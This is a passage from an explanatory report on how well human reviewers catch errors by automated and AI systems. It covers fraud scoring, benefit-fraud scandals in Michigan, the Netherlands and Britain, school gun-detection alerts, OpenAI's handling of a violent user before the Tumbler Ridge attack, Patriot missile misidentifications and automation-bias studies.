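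Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so its score and reasons add little to what they already know. The review band also contains the payments the model is least certain about, and its reasons may be less clear there than for a payment that scores 900. In interviews, the analysts asked instead to see how the highlighted facts compared with past decisions, and for the screen to direct them to the relevant details.

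The study had only three analysts, too few to randomly assign to conditions, so the researchers randomly assigned the payments instead. Every analyst worked first with only the payment details, then with the score, then with explanations. Part of the score's apparent benefit may therefore come from practice, although practice can't easily explain why the analysts slowed down again afterwards. They also received no feedback during the experiment, though in their normal work they regularly hear about their mistakes. With feedback, they might learn to use the explanations better.

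### Why an earlier experiment found something else

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with the same merchant and the same three analysts. The analysts were right 62% of the time with only the payment details, 51% when they also saw the score, and 57% to 60% when they had explanations too. The score seems to lower accuracy and explanations seem to reverse most of that drop, although no single explanation method was significantly better than the score alone.

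In that experiment, half of the payments were fraudulent, and the analysts could not escalate. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the high share of fraud could have misled the analysts, who were used to much less. The analysts did approve about three-quarters of the payments they saw without a score. That would be reasonable in their normal queue, but in this sample it meant missing most of the fraud.

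The mix of cases explains some of the disagreement but not all of it. If the analysts in the earlier study had reviewed a queue with 15% fraud and made each type of error at the same rate as before, they would have been right 77% of the time with the details only, almost exactly what the later study found. They would have been right only 72% of the time with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. The score would still appear harmful however the two types of error were weighted, because it led analysts in the earlier study both to miss more fraud and to decline more honest payments.

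The rest may be due to chance. The earlier study used only 200 payments for each of the two conditions without explanations, and the drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant only under the lenient 10% threshold the researchers chose. The later study was larger and closer to the analysts' real work, so its results deserve more weight.

### Money-laundering alerts

A bank can count how many money-laundering alerts its analysts close, but it can't easily work out what share of the laundering they catch. The analysts either close an alert or report the customer to the authorities, and they may never learn whether their suspicion was justified. There is also often no victim to tell the bank what it missed, whereas a shop hears from defrauded cardholders.

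The same problem affects tests of AI agents that investigate alerts and close the harmless ones. The most convenient test compares the agent's decisions with analysts' decisions on the same alerts, but this measures agreement rather than accuracy. If the analysts wrongly closed 30% of the real laundering cases, an agent that copied them perfectly would score 100% and miss the same 30%. A better test would include cases with known answers, or have experienced investigators re-examine a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the agent's conclusions.

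People can also review patterns instead of individual alerts. *From Explanation to Action* (Ding, Seleznev and colleagues, 2023) describes ALARM, a tool for this developed with the bank Capital One. An algorithm picks out unusual transactions and groups similar ones. An analyst decides whether a group is a criminal scheme or something harmless, such as a rise in spending at Christmas. If it is a scheme, the analyst edits a suggested rule until it covers the group and few other transactions. The bank then uses the rule to flag similar transactions in future.

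Using one rule to decide many transactions saves time, but a badly drawn rule will repeat the same mistake on all of them. Three fraud analysts tried the tool in case studies, which can show whether it is usable but not how often its users reach the right answer.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

A benefit agency that wrongly finds someone guilty of fraud can take away the money they live on, so its wrong flags do far more damage than a shop's.

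In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", because it followed decision trees that the agency had written. MiDAS looked for mismatches between what employers and claimants had reported, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If they didn't reply in time, MiDAS labelled the case deliberate fraud. It did the same if they ticked certain answers, even when they indicated that they had not meant to give false information. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could seize tax refunds and wages.

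The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

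That is about 34,000 reversals where the computer decided alone and 9,900 where an investigator was involved. (The higher error rate of 93% that the Associated Press (2017) reported comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had checked 22,427 cases.)

The gap suggests that investigators helped, but it doesn't show how much. The agency did not refer cases at random. The referred cases also included contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so the two groups differ in more than human review. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so neither row includes flagged cases that investigators looked at and dropped. The table therefore leaves out the false flags that investigators caught.

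Even so, 44% is a very high error rate for findings that a person had supposedly examined. One reason is that staff could use the same decision trees as the computer. These required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer the questionnaire, so an examiner who followed them would reach the computer's conclusion without learning anything new about the claimant.

The agency's method of calculating earnings was another reason. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $9,000 in nine weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining four weeks of the quarter. Spreading her pay this way makes it look as if she was earning about $690 a week while claiming. An investigator who accepted this method would wrongly conclude that she had committed fraud, however carefully they read her file.

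By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of those reversals, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Without the reversals for averaged wages, the rate would have been about 13%. Some of the claimants in that group may have been working, because the agency reversed any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't.

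Talking to claimants gave the agency new information in 15% of the reversals. In most of the reversals across the whole review, the agency had overpaid people who had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS could not judge intent, but a person can at least phone the claimant and ask what happened.

It is not always clear whether a person was involved. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness told the court that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the computer log marked each step as "batch", which meant MiDAS had made the change automatically. The steps took place seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

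CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions, which an examiner would then review. But an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a proposed decision, so accepting it would have been easier, even when it was wrong.

The agency's director switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. By then the system had been running for almost two years. If people who were free to ignore the decision trees had checked a small random sample of its early findings, they would have discovered such a high error rate much sooner.

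### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from low-income families, of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The scandal brought down the government. The authorities had used a model to score benefit applications for the risk of errors, but staff always decided who received benefits.

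Each month, the benefits office selected the applications with the highest risk scores, and staff checked them against the legal requirements. According to a report published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2024), new applicants had to wait for their money until staff had finished, while people who had asked to change an existing benefit continued to receive the old amount.

It would have been hard to tell these reviewers why the model had picked a particular family. The model combined its indicators, so one could strengthen or weaken the effect of another. According to a document in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, this makes it impossible to state the effect of any single indicator on a risk score. The score also depended on how the rest of the population scored. A reviewer could therefore tell from a high score that something might be wrong with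 an application, but not where to look.

A reviewer who went through the whole file might well find a problem, and even a minor one could be enough to act on. Until the end of 2019, the office applied the rules strictly, according to a government letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen. Staff could stop childcare benefit and demand repayment because some information was missing, or because a parent had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution. A reviewer could apply these rules correctly and still seriously harm a family. A clearer explanation of the score would not have prevented that, because the reviewer's decision was based on the rules, not the score.

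Reviewing each file also could not correct an unfair choice of whom to check. According to the Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. Suppose 10% of the families in each of two groups made a mistake in their paperwork, and the office checks 20% of one group but 5% of the other. If reviewers find every mistake and never accuse anyone wrongly, 2% of the families in the first group will lose money, compared with 0.5% in the second. Every individual decision is accurate, but families in the first group are four times as likely to be penalised for the same mistakes. Detecting this requires comparing the people selected with everyone who receives the benefit.

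The Dutch government eventually made such a comparison, looking at about 79,000 people whose applications staff had reviewed by hand between 2014 and 2019. That figure counts the people checked, not those wrongly accused, so the reviewers' error rate can't be calculated from it.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit, which most people lose if they move abroad. In 2024 it began using Home Office travel records to find claimants who appeared to have left the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how, after a promising pilot, the scheme stopped payments to thousands of eligible families.

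HMRC knew that the travel records alone could not show where someone lived. They came mainly from details that airlines collect before departure, so they included people who had booked a flight but never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family was flagged after their child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC also used only flight data at first, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry could appear never to have returned.

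The table shows what staff checked at each stage and when. The later figures come from a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026).

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August–October 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check employment records | Before contacting the family | After stopping payments | Before contacting the family |
| Payments stop | When the enquiry opens | When the enquiry opens | After the family has had a month to reply |
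| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by late July |
| Claimants found ineligible | 61% | 39% | Almost half of the first 650 or so closed |

HMRC told the auditors that staff made every decision to suspend payments in the first rollout. But those staff had less evidence than the staff in the pilot. In the pilot, experienced staff looked for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain, and this removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, so it moved the employment check, which it decided was too complicated for them, to the end of the process. The early checks that remained, such as whether the claimant had died or was already under investigation, had little to do with where the family lived.

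HMRC brought back a simpler version of the employment check at the end of October, after complaints from families and members of Parliament. By the middle of November, the check had led HMRC to restore 5,327 payments. HMRC eventually confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible, so the check identified about 37% of the wrong suspensions. If staff had done the check before suspending payments, the families it identified would not have lost any money. It would have missed the other 63%. Payroll records don't cover self-employed people, for example, or parents without jobs.

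The employment check may not explain the whole difference between the pilot and the rollout. HMRC also looked for absences over five years instead of one, which it had not planned and did not notice until later. After the complaints began, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, so some ineligible claimants may have kept their benefit. But it also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible. The number of claimants it classed as ineligible fell from about 9,600 in February 2026 to 9,300 in July, as people asked it to reconsider and supplied more evidence.

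Some errors were predictable enough that no one needed to review them individually. People in Northern Ireland often fly out and return through the Republic of Ireland, crossing a land border where no airline records their journey. HMRC investigated 826 people in Northern Ireland, of whom 744 (90%) were eligible. It now excludes Northern Ireland claimants who left through the Republic from these investigations.

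HMRC could also have waited for people to reply before it stopped their payments. In the pilot, 39% of the suspensions affected eligible families, but HMRC judged that the proportion of ineligible claimants was high enough to justify immediate suspension. Waiting would have cost little compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved. Child benefit in 2026–27 is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each other child. If the 9,300 ineligible families had one or two children each, paying them for another month would have cost between £1 million and £2 million, some of which HMRC could have reclaimed.

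It is too early to tell how accurate the second rollout is. Almost half of the claimants in cases closed by late July 2026 were ineligible, but early results can mislead. In November 2025, claimants were ineligible in only 8% of the closed cases from the first rollout, because HMRC had cleared many eligible families quickly and took longer to decide the rest.

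## Do reviewers of threat alerts stop false alarms and pass on real threats?

Reviewers of threat alerts can stop nearly all false alarms, but it is much harder to tell whether they pass on real threats. Staff in Baltimore County's schools have received thousands of gun alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Nobody can tell from that figure whether staff dismissed a real gun. Most of the other evidence comes from single incidents, which don't give error rates but do show where a process failed, often at a step other than the reviewer's decision.

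### A cancelled alert in Maryland

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School, was sitting on a bench with teammates. He had a bag of Doritos crisps. The Omnilert software that scans the school's camera footage flagged a possible gun. Baltimore County Public Schools gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
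| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a schools facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Allen said that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

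Reviewers correctly cancelled the alert, but the principal initially missed the message telling them so. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as another text message. Investigators noted that someone zooming in on a pupil's hand on a phone screen could overlook it. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

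Principals receive these alerts only for their information. But a principal who sees what looks like a pupil with a gun, and doesn't know that anyone has checked the alert, has a strong reason to call the police. If the gun had been real and the reviewers had been slow, that call might have saved lives.

The information became less accurate as people passed it on. By the time officers responded to the school, an unconfirmed software alert had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Yet one of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the police department, so someone there knew it was false 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

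Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department. Sending an alert to more people reduces the chance that everyone will miss a real gun but raises the chance that someone will act on a false alarm. Suppose each of 15 recipients overlooks the cancellation and calls for armed officers once in 10,000 alerts. Over 2,000 false alerts, that would produce about three needless police responses, even if the reviewers cancelled every one of those alerts.

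The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. Officials said they had trained administrators before switching the system on, but they could not produce attendance logs. Changing the format addresses the cause more directly than training does, because a screen that replaces the alert with the word "cancelled" helps even someone who has forgotten the training. The school system could also hold back the awareness message until the reviewers have decided. This would have delayed the message by two minutes at Kenwood, but in a real attack the principal would lose those two minutes.

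Allen is black, and his family asked whether race had played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which responded to the position and angle of his hand. The company blamed the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image. Software that doesn't use race as an input can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Researchers could test for that by comparing false-alert rates between groups of pupils. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, which nobody could determine by testing the software.

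### A confirmed clarinet in Florida

Seven weeks later, the reviewers themselves made the mistake at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. On December 9, 2025, a pupil in camouflage and a tactical vest walked down a corridor holding a clarinet like a shouldered rifle, according to the police report described in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*. He was dressed as a military character from a film for a Christmas dress-up day. ZeroEyes' software flagged the clarinet, and the company's reviewers passed the alert on as a suspected weapon.

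The school went into lockdown. A police officer searched classrooms and found nobody. Dispatchers then told the officer that the rifle might be a musical instrument, and the officer found the pupil in the band room, where other pupils were hiding.

ZeroEyes disputes that this was a commission error. Co-founder Sam Alaimo says in The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) that it was better to send the police than not to. He says superintendents and police chiefs want an alert if the reviewer has even "a fraction of a doubt". The district's superintendent also said the system had worked as intended.

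This can be a reasonable policy because the two errors do unequal harm. If failing to forward an alert about a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as causing a needless lockdown, reviewers should forward any alert with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real.

But a reviewer's leniency is useful only up to a point. Suppose the software raises 1,000 alerts, and one of them shows a real gun.

| Reviewers | False alerts passed on | Chance of passing on the real gun |
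|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 95% |
| Lenient | 100 | 99% |

The lenient reviewers cause 90 more lockdowns and are four percentage points more likely to pass on the gun, which works out to 2,250 more lockdowns for each additional gun passed on. In this example, leniency does more harm than good even if missing a gun is 1,000 times as bad as a lockdown. These numbers are invented, but a district needs real ones like them to know whether "a fraction of a doubt" is the right instruction.

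The policy also undermines the purpose of ZeroEyes's reviewers, which is to filter out its software's false positives. If the analysts, like the software, pass on doubtful cases, the police and the school have to identify the false alarms while pupils are already in hiding.

Vendors have an incentive to forward doubtful alerts, much like the outside security analysts who forward too many alarms for fear of missing one. A missed shooting could ruin a vendor, while a false lockdown mostly harms the school. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union adds that reviewers who are told that the computer has detected a gun, and that seconds may be critical, will err towards calling it a weapon. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one incident whether the reviewer was responding to this pressure or following company policy, since both would lead to the same decision.

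Somebody recognised the instrument within minutes. The Washington Post reports that this took a closer look at the flagged image, while News 6 reports that it took further review of the school's cameras. The reviewers mainly needed more time if the same image was enough, but more evidence if it took other footage. A ZeroEyes operator sees a still image, whereas reviewers at a competitor, VOLT AI, watch a few seconds of video from before and after the alert (Igbonoba, 2025, *AI in School Security*). A second reviewer, which EU law requires for some biometric matches, would probably add little if both people saw the same ambiguous still.

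Local knowledge might have helped too. Staff at the school knew it was a dress-up day, but a company analyst watching schools in many states probably did not. At a Texas district that uses VOLT AI, false alerts have included a theatre prop sword and a colour guard's imitation rifle, which a drama teacher or band director would recognise. Omnilert lets districts review their own alerts, as Baltimore County does. But a district that does this must have trained staff available whenever the cameras are running, while a vendor can spread the cost of a night shift across all its customers.

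Calling the incident a success also makes it harder to learn from. VOLT AI and similar companies use their reviewers' decisions to refine the software. If a company recorded the clarinet alert as correctly confirmed, it could train its software to flag more clarinets. The principal's letter to families treated the pupil's behaviour as the problem and asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. The pupil told police he hadn't realised how he was holding the instrument.

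### A gun that raised no alert

In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate. The school's gun-detection software did not detect the weapon because the attacker was too far from the cameras, according to CNN reporting cited by The Washington Post. Reviewers therefore had no alert to confirm.

The share of guns that a system like this catches is the software's sensitivity multiplied by the share of flagged real guns that reviewers confirm. If the software flags 60% of guns and reviewers confirm 95% of those, the school is alerted to 57% of guns. Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 60%, while software that flagged 80% would raise it to 76% if reviewers still confirmed 95%. Better review can't help when cameras are in the wrong places or a gun stays in a bag until the attack begins.

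Having a person also watch the footage would not help much. David Wrzesinski, the Texas district's safety director, points out that nobody paid to watch a camera could focus as consistently as the software, and the vigilance research that Bainbridge drew on supports this. Missed guns are a reason to add other ways of detecting danger, such as pupils telling teachers about threats.

Vendors tend to publish figures that leave out misses. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but its sensitivity can't be calculated without knowing how many weapons it failed to detect. Seminole County, which includes Lawton Chiles, pays $250,000 for the service and will not disclose whether ZeroEyes has ever stopped a real threat, according to TechSpot, a technology news site.

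A district could measure misses by having someone carry replica guns past its cameras when the buildings are empty. ZeroEyes demonstrated its system live at a high school in Seminole County in 2021, but a demonstration shows only that the software can detect a gun under chosen conditions. A useful test would use randomly chosen places and distances. It would also include crowds because, as the school safety expert Elisa Mula told Igbonoba, an intruder could avoid detection by walking in with a group of pupils.

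### A banned account and no call to the police

OpenAI's reviewers read text rather than images, and they usually have more than a few seconds to consider a conversation. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it.

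About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The software flagged the right account, and some of the people who saw the messages recognised the danger. The failure was in the decision about referral, and much of the fault lies in OpenAI's rule, which allowed referral only if there was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A reviewer who asked in June whether an attack was imminent could correctly have answered no, because it came about eight months later. The rule did not suit someone who returns to the subject of an attack for days without naming a date.

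There is a serious case for setting a high threshold for reports to the police. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many of them discuss violence because they are writing fiction, studying history or frightened by the news. If OpenAI wrongly reported one in every 100,000 of 500 million users, it would send the police the names of 5,000 harmless people. Some would face armed officers, as Allen did. Others might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, so it could no longer direct them to help. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* also raises the problem of surveillance by companies and governments.

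These reasons apply more strongly to widespread monitoring than to the decision OpenAI faced in June 2025. Its staff had already read the messages, so that part of the user's privacy was gone. Telling the police could still harm someone who might be innocent, but when an account has alarmed several trained employees, that harm has to be weighed against a risk far higher than the average user's.

The ban did little to reduce the risk of an attack. It removed one account without alerting anyone who could assess its user. OpenAI also could no longer learn from that account what the user was thinking. After the police released the attacker's name, the company found that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

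OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Reviewers can now judge that there may be a risk of imminent violence even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under these criteria if it discovered it today. In the letter, dated February 26, O'Leary also wrote that work with outside experts on the criteria began several months earlier, which suggests that some of it came before the attack. O'Leary does not mention any review of the accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria. Such a review would have been an easy way to find similar cases, because staff had already done most of the reading.

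OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff now assess each flagged conversation in context, along with the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it for a longer investigation using structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult cases. The standard for calling the police is still an imminent and credible risk, so the main change is in how much a user must say before reviewers conclude that there is such a risk.

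It is easy to judge the reviewers too harshly in hindsight. A fair judgement would require knowing how many other users wrote similar things that month and never hurt anyone. The police might also not have prevented the attack if they had been alerted. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still apologised in April 2026 for not alerting them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in California in September for failing to warn the police.

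OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But it has not published a figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the looser criteria increased referrals. It also hasn't said how many led to arrests or turned out to be harmless.

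One of the two examples OpenAI gives is a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore detained around June 20, so this referral can't be one of the 200. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators, like the precinct at Kenwood, received the alarming part without its context, and could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or was making up a story with him.

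OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but it has not committed to reporting how many referrals it makes in each country or how many accounts it bans. The most useful figures would be the share of referrals that police found credible and the results of following up a sample of cases that reviewers chose not to refer.

OpenAI is also adding milder responses than calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has also notified parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking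 its rules on violence. A mistaken pause is easy to reverse, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a police referral. Pausing or banning an account doesn't stop a person who has already decided to attack, though warning a parent might.

### A minute to decide

Patriot missile crews have much less time. The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies what the radar detects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing both men in the Tornado and the F/A-18's pilot.

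The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew appeared to be the target. They checked for the coded radio reply that identifies friendly aircraft and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

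The board found that the computer's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had focused on generic threats, with too little on recognising false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace that could have shown them a friendly aircraft was returning.

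These soldiers had the authority to hold fire, but they had only a minute to decide and almost no grounds for disagreeing with the computer. The missing reply seemed to confirm the classification, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter would not have replied either. The board concluded that if the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been a terrible choice if the missile had been real, so the classification criteria and the training mattered a great deal. Both could have been improved before the war, when there was more time.

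A Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18 on April 2 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile. In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that crews operated the system largely automatically and had learned to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, in which people could not keep up. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, the system was likely to misclassify at least one aircraft even if such errors were very rare. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

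Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied a similar judgement in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more experience were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how people used the advice.

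The researchers could not randomly assign how much experience people had with AI, so something else about the people with a little knowledge may explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong. Still, the result fits the British inquiry's concern about training. A course that teaches operators what a system can do, but gives them little practice with its mistakes, could leave them with the level of knowledge at which people trust AI most.

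### Time, evidence and the cost of each error

| Case | Time for the decision | What reviewers had | Harm from a false alarm | Harm from a missed threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | Under two minutes | Image of an object in a pupil's hand | Armed police confront a pupil | A school shooting |
| Lawton Chiles | Seconds | Image of a pupil in military costume | Lockdown and police search | A school shooting |
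| Tumbler Ridge | No fixed deadline | Several days of messages | Police investigate a harmless user | Eight people killed |
| Tornado | About a minute | Radar track and no friendly reply | Two aircrew killed | The battery's own crew killed |

More time did not always lead to a better decision. The Kenwood reviewers were right in under two minutes, while a dozen OpenAI staff had time to discuss their case and still did not call the police. More time helps when it brings new evidence. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's movements would have shown that it was not a missile. After banning the account, OpenAI could have waited months without learning anything more from it.

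The harm done by acting on a false alarm or missing a real threat also varies between cases, so the certainty a reviewer should require varies too. If firing at a friendly aircraft and failing to fire at a real missile would each kill about the same number of people, a crew should fire only if the threat is more than 50% likely to be real. A school can reasonably lock down at a far lower probability because a lockdown does much less harm than a shooting. But pointing guns at a pupil could end in a death, so it calls for stronger evidence than locking the doors.

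Schools have more ways to respond to an alert than a missile crew, which has few. A school can lock its doors while someone watches the next few seconds of video. It can also tell the police that the alert is unconfirmed, so that officers arrive knowing the object may not be a weapon.

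## Why do competent people approve an AI's errors?

Competent people approve an AI's errors for several reasons, which often overlap. They check less when a system is usually right, start from its answer and adjust too little, run short of time, or believe it knows more than they do. Some agree with it because disagreeing could damage their careers.

A single result rarely shows why people approved an error. Mosier and colleagues (1992) put pilots in a flight simulator with an engine on fire. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the other engine, and 75% of the pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that only 25% made that mistake with a traditional checklist. The pilots may not have looked at the instruments, or they may have looked and trusted the checklist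 more. Researchers need experiments that change one condition at a time to distinguish between these explanations.

### Checking less because the system is usually right

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed over-reliance largely to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give less attention to those that seem to need it least, such as checking a system that has worked well for weeks.

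Suppose a reviewer receives 200 outputs a day, 1% of them are wrong, and a careful check takes two minutes. Checking everything takes six hours and 40 minutes and finds two errors. Skipping half of the checks saves more than three hours and lets one error through, which the reviewer may never hear about. With each day like this, the reviewer becomes more confident that skipping checks is safe.

In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The problem disappeared when watching the engines was their only task. Simple faith in the automation would not explain why having less to do helped.

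Divided attention can't be the whole explanation, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer on scans or interpreting heart tracings. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) conclude from the same review that people trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. A radiologist with no distractions may still accept a doubtful result if checking it properly takes a lot of work.

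People can also put less effort into checking an AI's output even when they don't trust it too much. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants gave the AI's estimates too little weight, but they still put less effort into their own research when the AI's confidence was high.

### Staying close to the suggested answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or answer a person has just seen, even when trying to correct it. If anchoring is why competent people approve an AI's errors, a colleague's suggestion should influence them about as much as an AI's.

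*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The work deserved either 8 or 2, so the suggestion was always wrong by three points. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the deserved mark.

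| Deserved mark | Suggested mark | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the AI label increased the average error by 22%, or 0.30 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The label made no clear difference when the suggestion was too generous.

The error common to both labels was larger than the difference between them. Even when teachers thought a colleague had suggested the harsh mark, they ended up 1.38 points out, nearly half of the original error, although the list made the right mark easy to work out. Anchoring probably explains much of this. But no group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of the error may be ordinary disagreement about what the work deserved.

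The label mattered only for harsh marks. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains this by saying that people read strictness as competence. In the researchers' analysis, beliefs about the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect, but this is weak evidence because teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the study's finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and generous marks.

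The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and no clear effect on the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they give no reason to expect the staff keenest on AI to be the best at checking it.

### Time pressure and workload

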